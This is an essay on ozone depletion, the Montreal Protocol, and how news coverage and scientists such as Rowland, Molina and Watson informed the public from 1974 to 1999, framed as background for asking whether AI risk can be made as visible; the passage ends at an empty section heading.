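# How the public was told about ozone loss, and whether AI risk can be made as visible

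## The ozone layer, its loss, and why people had to be told about it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of the air's ozone is in the ozone layer, a band of the stratosphere roughly 15 to 35 kilometres above the ground. The layer absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun, which damages DNA in plants and animals and causes sunburn and skin cancer in people, according to NASA's *World of Change*, a series of yearly ozone maps with commentary. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, were destroying the layer. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe thinning over Antarctica each spring, the "ozone hole". Two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and later amendments to the treaty required phasing them out. By the late 1990s most people in rich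 countries had heard of the danger through news reports, satellite maps and health warnings, although none of them had seen it. It is harder to establish whether their concern had much to do with the treaty.

### How CFCs reach and destroy ozone

Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. The compounds are so stable in the lower atmosphere that they circulate there for decades without reacting, long enough for some to reach the stratosphere. There the ozone layer no longer shields them from ultraviolet light, which breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands. NASA estimates that about 80 per cent of the chlorine now in the stratosphere comes from human sources. Human-made bromine compounds are far scarcer but even more destructive. Over Antarctica,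 the cold makes the ozone loss worse because clouds form in the stratosphere during the polar night. Schröder's *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, an article for Germany's Max Planck Society, describes how the first sunlight of spring sets off a chain of reactions on the clouds' surfaces that frees chlorine to attack ozone at full intensity.

### How much ozone, how much ultraviolet

Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units. At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, 100 units of ozone would form a layer 1 millimetre thick. An ordinary value is around 300 units, so the whole ozone layer would be about 3 millimetres thick under those conditions. Scientists define the ozone "hole" as the area over Antarctica where ozone falls below 220 units, because nobody had observed a lower value before 1979. The word is a metaphor, since some ozone always remains. The lowest reading in NASA's series,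 on 30 September 1994, was 73 units.

The part of sunlight that matters here is UV-B, the band of ultraviolet with wavelengths between about 280 and 315 nanometres. Ozone absorbs most of it, and what gets through burns skin and damages DNA. A simple rule links the amount of ozone to the strength of skin-burning ultraviolet at the ground:

UV ∝ (ozone)^−RAF

The radiation amplification factor (RAF) for sunburn is about 1.2. If ozone falls by a tenth, from 300 to 270 units, the ratio of new to old is 0.9. Raising 0.9 to the power of −1.2 gives about 1.13, so burning ultraviolet rises by about 13 per cent. The factor is approximate and varies somewhat with the height of the Sun and the amount of ozone. At 1.1, the same loss would give a rise of 12 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the sky changes, which is usually untrue outdoors.

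### Why nobody could notice

People cannot see UV-B, and the warmth they feel from sunlight comes from other wavelengths. UV-B does burn skin, but the burn appears hours later and gives no indication of its cause. With 13 per cent more burning ultraviolet, someone who would normally burn after 30 minutes would burn after about 26. A sunbather could not tell that difference from the effect of a clearer sky or an earlier start on the beach.

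Recent European measurements show that the weather can hide the effect of ozone loss on ultraviolet. At northern latitudes between 35 and 60 degrees, average ozone is 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 level, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026), a Portuguese-language summary of figures from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). By the rule above, that shortfall adds about 2.5 per cent to burning ultraviolet. The same article reports that yearly ultraviolet doses in Europe have risen by up to 20 per cent since 1995, and attributes four-fifths of the increase to reduced cloud. Any European who sensed that the Sun had become stronger over those decades would mostly have been noticing the loss of cloud.

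Other features of the problem kept it out of ordinary experience. Skin cancer takes years or decades to appear and has causes besides ozone loss, so no doctor could trace a particular tumour to a particular gas. A spray can containing CFCs worked normally and did not harm the people in the room. The deepest losses occurred over a continent with no permanent population. The danger could therefore be detected only with instruments, and the public had to learn of it from the people who read them.

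Ozone loss was awkward to explain because the striking picture and the risk to health were largely in different places. The hole lay over Antarctica, and its edge only sometimes reached the far south of South America. Most people who heard the warnings lived under a layer that had lost a few per cent of its ozone. Both losses had the same cause, but a listener could easily combine them and wrongly believe that a hole had opened overhead. People giving the warnings had some reason not to discourage that belief.

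### From hypothesis to phase-out

Worry about the ozone layer began in the early 1970s, when Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, warned that nitrogen oxides from the engines of supersonic airliner fleets could damage it. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland hypothesised in *Nature* that CFCs were accumulating in the stratosphere and destroying ozone there. They predicted this from chemistry before anyone had measured a loss. They expected the destruction at an altitude of around 40 kilometres, which was about 20 kilometres too high by Schröder's account, but their central idea was correct. The three chemists shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

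The Antarctic finding came eleven years later, in 1985, when scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported from ground-based measurements at the Halley research station that ozone was thinning dramatically each spring. NASA's satellite measurements then showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. The hole had already been deepening quickly before the public, or most scientists, knew about it. The lowest value measured by satellite each year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979, when the record starts, to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. It first went below 100 in 1991.

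Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force in 1989. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, though popular histories, including Schröder's, often describe it as a ban. The parties agreed to end CFC production altogether in London in 1990, with a deadline of 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The difference matters for any argument about public opinion, because there were several decisions to explain, and people knew much more about the hole in 1990 than in 1987.

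At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, said that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### The layer in 2025 and 2026

NASA (2025) and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average area of 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season. It ranked only fourteenth smallest of 46 on the full satellite record, which starts in 1979 and includes the years when the hole was still forming. The amount of missing ozone was also relatively low. WMO (2026) calculated a maximum deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

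In 2026 the ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, though not as deep as other large ones, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Its average area was about 25 million square kilometres. On 18 September it reached about 27 million, roughly 90 per cent of the single-day record set in 2000, according to figures from the two agencies reported in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

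The weather explains the swing, since the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere changes slowly. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, forms around Antarctica and traps very cold air, in which the ozone-destroying clouds can form. Large weather systems rising from the lower atmosphere normally disturb the ring and break it up. In August and September 2026 those disturbances were unusually weak, and the vortex stayed large and cold. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting substances had remained at the peak they reached in 2000.

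Recovery is visible in long-term averages and in the chlorine record, but a single year's map can mislead in either direction. Since about 2000, levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third, relative to the levels before the hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, citing the 2022 international scientific assessment, projects that ozone will return to 1980 values by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. NASA now expects the Antarctic return in the 2070s.

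Such dates have slipped before. In the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, the researcher Lickley notes that the 2022 assessment put the expected return 17 years later than the 2006 assessment did. Her team attributes part of the delay to better estimates of how long the chemicals last in the air, and part to higher-than-expected emissions from old equipment and from factories that use the chemicals as raw material. A study led by the Swiss institute Empa, summarised in Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), finds that such industrial emissions could delay full recovery from 2066 to 2073. The full text of the next international assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). These revisions don't cast doubt on the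 direction of change, but "the ozone hole is healing" describes a process that will take about another half-century.

### The claim that public concern did it

A familiar account of the Montreal Protocol gives much of the credit to the public. In this account, people learned that ozone loss could give them skin cancer, and they saw a hole on a map. They feared for themselves and their children, so they supported controls on CFCs, and that support led governments to act. The story appeals to people who worry about other invisible dangers, including the risks of advanced AI, because it looks repeatable.

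It combines three causal links, any of which could fail while the others held. One is that the message made people concerned. Evidence for this link would need to show that people grew more worried about ozone after encountering the warnings or the maps, and that the general rise in environmental concern in the late 1980s does not fully explain the increase. The effects of the warnings and the maps also need to be separated. Scientists could warn of skin cancer as soon as they had the 1974 hypothesis, but the hole and its maps date from 1985 and after, so the maps cannot explain any earlier alarm.

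Concern must then lead to support for controls, but it may not. A frightened person may buy a hat and sunscreen, which protect the wearer but not the ozone layer. Another may give up spray cans and think the problem is solved, or may favour a ban only while the substitutes are cheap. Polls about whether people are worried do not measure which controls they would accept.

It is hard to show that public support changed policy, mostly because this requires evidence about dates and motives. Officials would have to have known what the public wanted and done something they would not otherwise have done. Scientists may have persuaded governments directly, or manufacturers may have dropped their opposition once they could sell a replacement. In either case, the public would have supported the policy without causing it. A treaty can also increase public support, because news of it may be how many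 people first hear of the problem.

Schröder writes that the West German public first grasped the danger in late November 1987, when the news magazine *Der Spiegel* put a black hole and a giant spray can on its cover. Governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol some ten weeks earlier. His date is a journalist's judgement, not backed by a poll. If it is right, widespread German alarm came too late to produce the 1987 agreement and could only have influenced the tightening of the treaty in 1990 and 1992.

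## News coverage of ozone loss from 1974 to 1999

Schröder dates West German alarm to a magazine cover of November 1987. Counts of newspaper articles give a better idea of when ozone loss became news and how much coverage had appeared before governments acted. In *Transnationale Umweltpolitik zum Schutz der Ozonschicht*, the sociologist Grundmann (1999) counted articles about CFCs and ozone from 1974 to 1990 in three American newspapers (the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*) and several West German newspapers and magazines. For articles from 1984 onward, he also recorded whether the event that prompted them was scientific or political.

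His counts show two waves of coverage with a long gap between them. The first peaked in 1975 and was mainly American. The second peaked in 1988 in West Germany and in 1989 in the United States.

| Years | United States | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1977 | Peak in 1975; 67 articles in the *New York Times* in the first two years | Much less coverage than in the US |
| 1978–1984 | Low | Equally low |
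| 1985 | Almost none | Low |
| 1986 | More than 20 articles | Rising |
| 1987 | More than twice the 1986 figure | Twice the 1986 figure |
| 1988 | Rising | Twice the 1987 figure; peak |
| 1989 | Peak | Below the peak |

### The spray-can stories

Walter Sullivan, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, published his first article on ozone loss on 27 September 1974, a few months after Molina and Rowland's paper. Over the next three years the story reached his newspaper's front page eight times. Grundmann attributes the early interest partly to Sullivan's standing and partly to the idea that people might be endangering life on Earth by using deodorant, which sounded like science fiction. Several headlines played on the idea of the world ending in a hiss, including "Not with a Bang, but a Pffft" in the *New York Times* in December 1975.

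Spray cans made a good news story, and it was fair to single them out. In the mid-1970s the world produced nearly 700,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, and more than half went into aerosols. In the United States, most of the aerosol share was in personal care products. The chemists who wanted controls proposed starting with sprays because substitutes such as hand pumps already existed. Readers therefore learned, in the same article, about an invisible danger and a bathroom product that contributed to it and could easily be replaced. Later stories about refrigerators and insulating foam offered no such simple remedy.

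This first wave of coverage depended heavily on the *New York Times*, which published over 100 articles in the first decade of the controversy. The *Wall Street Journal* published 28 and the *Washington Post* 10. Americans also heard about ozone from television, local newspapers and magazines such as the *New Yorker*, which ran a long and widely cited article by Paul Brodeur in 1975.

Newspapers sometimes reported the same event differently. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences published its report on CFCs. The next morning, the *New York Times* headline said that scientists supported cutting aerosol propellants to protect the ozone layer, while the *Washington Post* headline said that a science panel opposed a ban. Both headlines had some basis in the report. The panel judged Molina and Rowland's hypothesis essentially correct, but advised the government that it could wait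 up to two years before regulating. It had also halved its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from 14 to 7 per cent, because of new findings about chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up some of the chlorine. Most journalists treated the report as a confirmation, and within weeks federal officials announced that they would end the non-essential use of CFCs in sprays, with the ban following in 1978.

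Household use of CFCs in the United States fell by more than 20 per cent between 1975 and 1977, and a chemical-industry survey found in 1975 that spray cans had already become much less popular. This is the best evidence from the period that the warnings changed what people did, but it is imperfect because manufacturers were changing their products at the same time. Johnson Wax announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, so its customers could then cut their use without having read about ozone. Cutting down on CFCs also took people very little effort.

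### The quiet years and the second wave

After 1978, coverage dropped to a low level in both countries and stayed there. Grundmann judged that by 1985 the ozone problem practically did not exist for the American public. Ozone over Antarctica was thinning quickly in those years, but no one had yet announced a hole, and spray cans, the focus of coverage in the 1970s, no longer contained CFCs.

*National television evening news coverage of ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect*, a sociology dissertation from the University of Tennessee, suggests a way to understand the gap. It uses transcripts of every segment on either subject from the American networks' national evening news between 1974 and 1989, and codes the claims of five groups: scientists, industry spokespeople, politicians, environmentalists and ordinary citizens. It does this to test a four-stage model of social problems by the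 sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse. First, people assert that a condition is harmful and get it recognised as a public issue. Officials then respond. Next, critics complain that the response is inadequate, and finally some of them give up on official channels and set up alternatives.

The dissertation broadly confirms the model, though television coverage did not move neatly from stage to stage. Claims and counterclaims appeared throughout, and each group entered or left the coverage as events made it more or less relevant. On this reading, the American spray-can ban was an official response that closed the argument for a time, and the second wave reopened it by showing that the response had not been enough. The model describes the sequence well but does not explain why the complaint returned in 1986 rather than 1981. Explaining that timing requires the Antarctic discovery and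 the start of treaty negotiations.

Coverage revived quickly, but from almost nothing. The American national press carried more than 20 articles in 1986 and more than twice as many in 1987. If the articles had been split equally among the three newspapers, each paper would have run one every seven or eight weeks in 1986 and every three or four weeks in 1987. The *New York Times* alone printed over 100 articles from 1985 to 1990, and by then the other two papers were covering the subject almost as much. Most of the second wave must therefore have come after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

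In West Germany the number of articles doubled each year until 1988. *Der Spiegel* named the ozone hole on a cover in the summer of 1986, beside a picture of Cologne cathedral standing in water. The subject first reached a newspaper's front page in July 1987, in the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*. Attentive Germans could therefore have known of the danger well before November 1987, which does not quite fit Schröder's account. But Schröder is right that the heaviest coverage came after the treaty.

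### Science or politics as the occasion

American news outlets gave ozone loss little coverage before September 1987. The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 and the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April were far bigger stories, and influenza and city smog also got more coverage than ozone. Grundmann finds that after the discovery of the hole, political events prompted American articles more often than scientific events did. If Americans had learned of a hole and a cancer risk from the news and then pressed their government to act, one would expect more coverage before September 1987, most of it prompted by scientific findings.

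The people quoted fit that pattern. Apart from Rowland and Molina, the advocates of controls who appeared most in the American national press included the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, the chief American negotiator, the director of the United Nations Environment Programme, Robert Watson of NASA and two people from environmental organisations. Most of them were already working on the treaty or on the assessments behind it. Much of the news in 1986 and 1987 therefore came from the negotiations that it is popularly supposed to have caused.

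That finding is limited because Grundmann coded what prompted an article, and an article about a hearing or a round of talks can be full of frightening science. When the Associated Press covered the treaty in 1987, it quoted Peter Usher, a United Nations meteorologist, who said that without the treaty "Life on Earth was at risk within a century". Few readers would have remembered that as a story about diplomacy. The categories can also overlap. In November 1986, the *New York Times* reported a government agency's forecast of skin cancers, which could reasonably count as either science or politics.

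A small number of articles may also have mattered if policymakers read them. Officials and members of Congress read the *New York Times*, which had printed a satellite map of the thinning in November 1985. The press would then have played a real part by reaching a few hundred people in Washington, and public worry would hardly have been necessary.

West German coverage had a different balance, with scientific news unusually prominent until politics overtook it after 1989. The contrast is less clear because the scientists involved were often making political demands. In January 1986 a working group of the German Physical Society held a press conference to warn of a "climate catastrophe", and named CFCs among the causes. The *Frankfurter Rundschau* printed the group's appeal in full that September. Grundmann concludes that this climate warning, not the ozone hole, set off the rise in German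 coverage.

### Several environmental stories at once

The German case is one example of a more general process described in Mazur and Lee's (1993) study of environmental issues in US national news. They argue that in the late 1980s the *New York Times* and a few other major news organisations, together with their sources, put the global environment on the American list of national problems. Nobody seems to have planned this. A few separate problems, each with its own concerned people, happened to become important news at about the same time.

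One of the mechanism's two parts is the influence of a few leading outlets. Editors and producers elsewhere watch what these outlets treat as important, so a subject that a few reporters and their regular sources keep in the news can spread quickly. Grundmann's figures are at least consistent with this. The *New York Times* was far ahead of its two rivals in the 1970s, and they had nearly caught up by the late 1980s. This doesn't show that the rivals were copying, since all three could have been responding to the same events.

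News stories about different environmental problems also reinforced each other. Ozone loss, climate change, the burning of rainforests and the extinction of species had different causes and campaigners, but they were easy to connect. CFCs destroy ozone and trap heat. Burning a forest releases carbon dioxide and destroys the habitat of its species. A reporter writing about one of these problems had a reason to mention another, and after enough such articles all of them could look like parts of one global crisis. The importance of each new story was then already established. Mazur and Lee find that attention to each problem increased attention to the others, and that journalists came to stress what the problems had in common.

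If they are right, big environmental news need not crowd ozone out, even when it takes far more space. Chernobyl got far more coverage than ozone in 1986, yet Grundmann lists it, along with chemical accidents on the Rhine, among the events that made West Germans more sensitive to environmental dangers, so they were already uneasy when they heard about the ozone hole.

The argument also makes it harder to give the hole, or its picture, sole credit for the attention it received, since part of that attention would have come from the other environmental problems in the news in the late 1980s. The study can't determine how large a part, because there is no comparable period in which ozone made news and the other problems did not, except perhaps 1975. That year is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory, because the spray-can stories reached a peak without a hole, a satellite map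 or simultaneous alarm about rainforests, although the wider environmental movement of the early 1970s may have had some of the same effect.

### Decline after 1990

Mazur (1998) returned to the subject to ask why the attention had not lasted. American media covered four global hazards prominently from 1987 to 1990: climate change, ozone depletion, rainforest destruction and species extinction. Experts had known about all four for years. By his account, other countries soon took up these hazards, but American coverage fell after 1990 and did not recover much between 1992 and 1996. Conditions in those years should have favoured a recovery, since global warming and other problems were getting worse and the Clinton administration, which took office in 1993, was at least ostensibly sympathetic.

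West German coverage was already rising in 1986, after a warning by German physicists, and it peaked a year before American coverage. This fits one part of this account badly, because it suggests West Germany was not simply following an American surge.

Ozone loss was still getting worse during this decline. The record low over Antarctica came in 1994, when American interest in global hazards had been low for several years. Coverage had been scarce while the hole was forming and was falling again when the hole was deepest, so the amount of news was a poor guide to the danger in both periods.

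In 1990 governments agreed by treaty to end CFC production. If political conflict had prompted most of the articles, the agreement left less to report. This probably accounts for some of the fall in coverage, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because coverage of climate change and rainforests also fell, and no treaty had settled those issues. The shared decline is easier to explain if coverage of each issue had encouraged coverage of the others, so that when several lost their novelty, the rest received less attention too.

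Grundmann's yearly counts of news coverage are highest in 1988 and 1989, and Mazur finds no lasting recovery afterwards. Grundmann's counts stop in 1990, so they cannot rank 1992, when a NASA warning about the Arctic brought a burst of alarm and a *Time* cover. Still, the studies do not support 1992 as the peak, and it is better described as a sharp, short rise during a general decline. By 1993, some articles were about the coverage itself. Sports Illustrated's *Garbage Time* (1993) attacked the misinformation about ozone then circulating in the mass media.

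Later alarms tended to come just before meetings of the treaty's parties. Grundmann finds the timing remarkably good and gives examples from London in 1990, Copenhagen in 1992 and Vienna in 1995. In September, before the Vienna meeting, WMO reported that ozone was disappearing faster than at any time since the early 1980s. In November it said that the hole had not grown further. Three weeks later Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, urged developing countries to phase out the chemicals early, arguing that forecasts of a growing hole had proved correct. Grundmann regards the sequence as staged alarm, but there is a less suspicious explanation for part of it. The Antarctic hole is largest in September or October, so new figures are bound to appear shortly before a meeting in November or December. Editors also have more reason to run an ozone story in the week of a conference.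 The season cannot explain the alarm before the London meeting, which was in June, but editors' interest in the conference could.

### The arguments in the articles

Howland (2006), in *Good press, bad press*, tried to measure directly what news articles argued, which cannot be learned from counting them. He examined more than 1,000 articles on the ozone hole and climate change published from 1980 to 2004 by the Associated Press, United Press International and the *New York Times*, and supplemented them with interviews. He coded each argument by whether it was for or against, who made it (scientists, the US government, industry, environmentalists and so on), and what it was about: the problem itself, a proposed policy, support for it, its feasibility or someone's accountability.

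Howland concludes that the timing and structure of the arguments about ozone paralleled the success of the Montreal Protocol in the United States. The arguments about climate change were still contested at the end of the period he studied, and uncertainty was a constant theme. He blames this on a combination of industry lobbying, reporters' habit of balancing opposing sides, and scientists who would not or could not put their work in context.

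The comparison is useful because the same news organisations covered both subjects, often in the same years. It suggests that the two cases differed more because of how far the people quoted agreed than because of any general reluctance in the American press to report environmental danger. But the parallel between coverage and policy does not establish that the press influenced policy. If journalists mostly quote officials, scientists and companies, and those people come to agree on a policy, the arguments in print will converge whether or not the press had any influence. Howland's study period also starts in 1980, so it leaves out the years when Americans first heard of the danger and their government banned most CFC sprays.

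### What article counts say about readers

A count of articles gives each one the same weight, although readers do not. A front-page story and a paragraph on page 30 would each add one to the total, as would each of the two contradictory headlines of September 1976.

Story counts also leave out audience size. The researcher Trumbo found 207 stories on global warming in the magazine *New Scientist* and 81 on the three American networks together, including 34 on ABC's evening news, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*. But a single evening broadcast reached many times more people than an issue of *New Scientist*. Grundmann's newspaper counts have the same weakness as a guide to what the American public saw, especially since many Americans first saw the ozone hole on television.

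Even a perfect measure of how much coverage people saw would not show how worried they were. The same article cites climate polls alongside Trumbo's work. The share of people who had heard of the greenhouse effect barely changed between 1981 and 1987, from 38 to 40 per cent, then rose to 86 per cent within a few years. Concern also rose between 1987 and 1989 but had weakened by 1993, though people had evidently not forgotten what they had learned. If ozone followed the same course, the heavy coverage of the late 1980s could explain why nearly everyone had heard of the hole, but it would not show that they stayed worried about it or wanted any particular policy.

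Public concern can also influence news coverage. Editors print more about subjects they think already interest their readers, so public concern may have caused some of the increase in articles after 1986.

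## Rowland, Molina, Watson and other scientists in public

Reporters could not observe ozone loss themselves, so their stories depended on which scientists would talk to them and how far those scientists would go beyond their data. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned the public of the danger and told governments what to do about it. Robert Watson, who ran the international reviews of the evidence, kept his views on policy out of his public statements. Joseph Farman and Jonathan Shanklin published a graph that few people noticed at first.

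### A press conference in Atlantic City

Rowland was a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Molina had just joined him as a postdoctoral researcher when they worked out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere in late 1973. Their paper appeared in *Nature* the following June and, Rowland (1987) recalled, went almost unnoticed. He expected a journal's referees to delay a longer account, so over the summer he and Molina wrote one as a 150-page report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his research. They took five copies to the American Chemical Society's meeting in Atlantic City that September. The society organised a press conference, national coverage followed, and within weeks about 250 more copies had gone out. In late October the National Academy of Sciences hastily convened a panel of five, including Rowland, to judge how urgent the problem was.

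At the press conference, Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear in the next 50 years, according to *Ozone Warning*, a July 1988 profile of him in the Los Angeles Times. Molina writes in *Mario J. Molina*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize website, that he and Rowland had decided to inform policymakers and the news media as well as other scientists. Rowland also called immediately for a ban on CFC aerosols, according to Andersen and Gonzalez (2012) in *Frank Sherwood Rowland*, an obituary by two people who had worked on the Montreal Protocol. Because Rowland both publicised the danger and recommended a ban from the start, it is hard to tell which of the two brought the results, or the trouble that followed.

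Rowland then spent several years testifying before half a dozen state legislatures and Congress, where two senators held nine hearings on ozone in 1975 and 1976. Molina and Ralph Cicerone, another atmospheric scientist, also testified. But Cicerone, Molina and Blake (2012) recall in *Retrospective. F. Sherwood Rowland (1927-2012)* that Rowland was particularly generous with his time when legislators were considering a law.

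The results were mixed. Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in June 1975, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. That month, a federal task force put off its decision until the National Academy had reported. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's case against CFCs for lack of evidence.

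Two federal agencies banned CFC sprays after the National Academy's 1976 report. *F. Sherwood Rowland*, a memoir for the Academy (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022), says instead that Congress banned them on the basis of testimony by Rowland, Molina, Cicerone and others. The testimony probably helped to put the question before government, but the agencies had waited for a report from a body that was not asking for a ban.

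### The industry's replies

CFC manufacturers called the hypothesis "purely speculative", announced their own study and suggested that natural causes such as volcanoes probably explained any loss of ozone. The charge of speculation had some merit in 1974, since nobody had measured a loss. Chemists also had reason to admire CFCs, which had replaced poisonous, flammable or explosive refrigerants. Rowland told Ochert (1999), in *A warm weather warning*, that business people saw the claim about underarm deodorant as environmentalism gone mad.

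Other replies targeted Rowland personally. In August 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the Soviet secret service was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Senator Dale Bumpers, who held some of the hearings, remembered the industry trying to present Rowland as an oddball with a crazy scheme. Industry observers told the Los Angeles Times that company officials often followed him to talks, where they watched from a distance or asked hostile questions.

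Rowland's friends and opponents described his manner differently. Cicerone and colleagues write that he was unfailingly polite and never exaggerated, and that his credibility grew as a result. Igor Sobolev, a consultant on the chemical industry's CFC panel, found him impatient and sometimes very sarcastic. At a meeting in 1987, Rowland dismissed the idea that winds and weather caused the Antarctic loss as the "tooth fairy theory". Both descriptions come from people with a side in the dispute, and both could be true, since Rowland spent 14 years answering the same objections.

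Rowland's conduct in 1976 is better evidence of whether advocacy had distorted his science. While campaigning for a ban, he and Molina published the chlorine nitrate finding, which weakened their own case and led the Academy to halve its estimate of ozone loss. Cicerone and colleagues think it extremely important that the correction came from Rowland and Molina and not from a critic.

### What advocacy cost Rowland

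Rowland himself gave the most specific account of the professional consequences. Gaffney (2007), in *Interview of F. Sherwood Rowland*, recorded him saying that from 1975 until about 1988 no American from outside his group applied to him for a postdoctoral position, and no chemistry department invited him to speak. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, who knew him well, also write that seminar invitations dried up for almost a decade. These are recollections, but the 1988 profile supports them with statements made at the time. Rowland said then that the flood of new invitations meant someone had lifted a ban. A senior official of the Environmental Protection Agency told the newspaper that the agency had come under pressure to leave him out of meetings, or at least to invite an industry scientist to counter him.

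Chemistry departments may have stopped inviting Rowland partly because he changed fields. In 1973 he had moved from radiochemistry, where he had made his name, into atmospheric chemistry, which many chemists avoided because it involves so many variables at once. But the change of field does not explain why the invitations returned so suddenly in 1988, after the treaty and after DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had promised to stop making them.

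Rowland kept his career. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Department of Energy, supported his work for 38 years from 1956, and he could still recruit excellent postdoctoral researchers from the University of Tokyo. The National Academy elected him in 1978. In 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal grants and presenting at least ten papers a year. Andersen and Gonzalez say that sceptics influenced other sources of funding but, fortunately, never the Commission. A younger scientist without a secure post and a loyal funder would have risked much more by doing what Rowland did.

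Rowland told Gaffney that people whose own work was close to the subject came to see that there was a lot of science behind the hypothesis, while those further away found it easier to call it ridiculous. If he was right, his reputation suffered most among people who could not easily check his work, including many other chemists.

### Watson as the neutral assessor

In March 1988 the American public-television programme *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* planned a discussion between a representative of DuPont, Rowland and a scientist from an environmental organisation. DuPont's public affairs manager complained that the panel would only set environmentalists against business. He suggested replacing one of the two critics with a "true, objective scientist", Robert Watson, and the reporter dropped Rowland.

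Watson had just chaired a NASA panel on ozone loss, on which Rowland had served. Nine days before the broadcast, NASA had published the panel's finding that ozone above the United States fell by 2.3 per cent between 1969 and 1987, with winter losses of up to 6.2 per cent. Viewers would have heard much the same science from either man, but for DuPont the difference was that Rowland had spent 14 years saying what should be done about ozone loss.

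Watson, a British chemist working for NASA, had gained his standing through the assessments. Until the late 1970s, countries reviewed the evidence separately, each usually through a single scientific institution, and anyone who disliked the conclusions could dismiss them as one country's view. Watson pushed for joint reviews with common technical standards and no say for sponsors over the scientific outcome. The first, in three volumes, came out in 1986, shortly before the treaty negotiations began. Any government that disputed it would be disagreeing with scientists from many countries, possibly including its own.

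He kept recommendations out of the assessments and his public statements. Some years later, he explained his position at a symposium in Washington. He said that scientists should not prescribe policy, but that as individual citizens they can and should say how to interpret the science for policymakers (Science News, *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*).

A scientist who stays neutral in this way can still have a good deal of influence. Watson chose which results delegates saw, and he showed them NASA's maps of the ozone hole although the negotiators had officially set the hole aside. Diplomats who saw a vivid picture of a growing hole hardly needed to be told to act. His restraint gave opponents no proposal to attack, but it also made his influence harder to see. In the obituary *F. Sherwood Rowland*, Grundmann (2012), a sociologist who had interviewed both men, praises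 Rowland for the opposite approach, arguing openly for controls and not hiding behind "the science".

### Farman, Shanklin and Solomon

Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 as a physics graduate with no training in meteorology. One of his jobs was to clear a backlog of handwritten ozone readings from the Halley research station, which covered the decade when ozone began to fall. He prepared a graph for visitors to the Survey's open day in 1983. Newspapers were reporting that spray cans and Concorde could destroy ozone, and he wanted to reassure people that the latest figures were no different from those of 20 years earlier. That was true of the data as a whole, but the spring values seemed to be getting lower.

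A plot showing a steady fall in the lowest 11-day average ozone level each spring convinced the team. Farman proposed a chemical explanation that linked the fall to CFCs, and their colleague Brian Gardiner checked the quality of the measurements. The team made no public appeal, but they had thought about how their evidence would look. Their paper in *Nature* in May 1985 showed ozone and CFC levels on one graph, with the CFC scale upside down so that the two moved together. Shanklin was slightly surprised that the journal allowed it.

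Farman remembered little immediate response from other scientists or the press. That October the American embassy in London invited him to meet Watson, who had brought NASA's satellite maps, and Farman recalled that events moved much faster after that. His colleague Shanklin had already written in 1983 to the head of a centre in California that analysed satellite ozone data, asking whether the data also showed low values, and he remembers no reply. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, posted a letter from the British group dated October 1983, together with a response. If this is the letter Shanklin had in mind, someone did answer it, but the exchange did not lead to an earlier discovery.

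Fieldwork led Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, to explain ozone loss to the public. In 1986 she led an American expedition to Antarctica to find out what was causing the ozone hole. She had also worked with Rowland on the theory of the polar-cloud reactions that release chlorine. At a later assessment meeting in Switzerland, the two of them and several colleagues discussed how to explain the results to people outside the field. Solomon and Rowland wrote "Common questions about the ozone layer", and later assessments included updated versions. "Common questions" gave readers the assessors' own answers and made no recommendation.

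Solomon has since interpreted the episode as well as the chemistry. At the Washington symposium she said that people had understood that ozone loss would mean more skin cancer and would happen in their lifetimes, whereas climate change lacked the same immediacy and personal impact. Her view has been influential and she was well placed to form it, but it is an expert's recollection of public opinion rather than a measurement.

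### How scientists kept their authority

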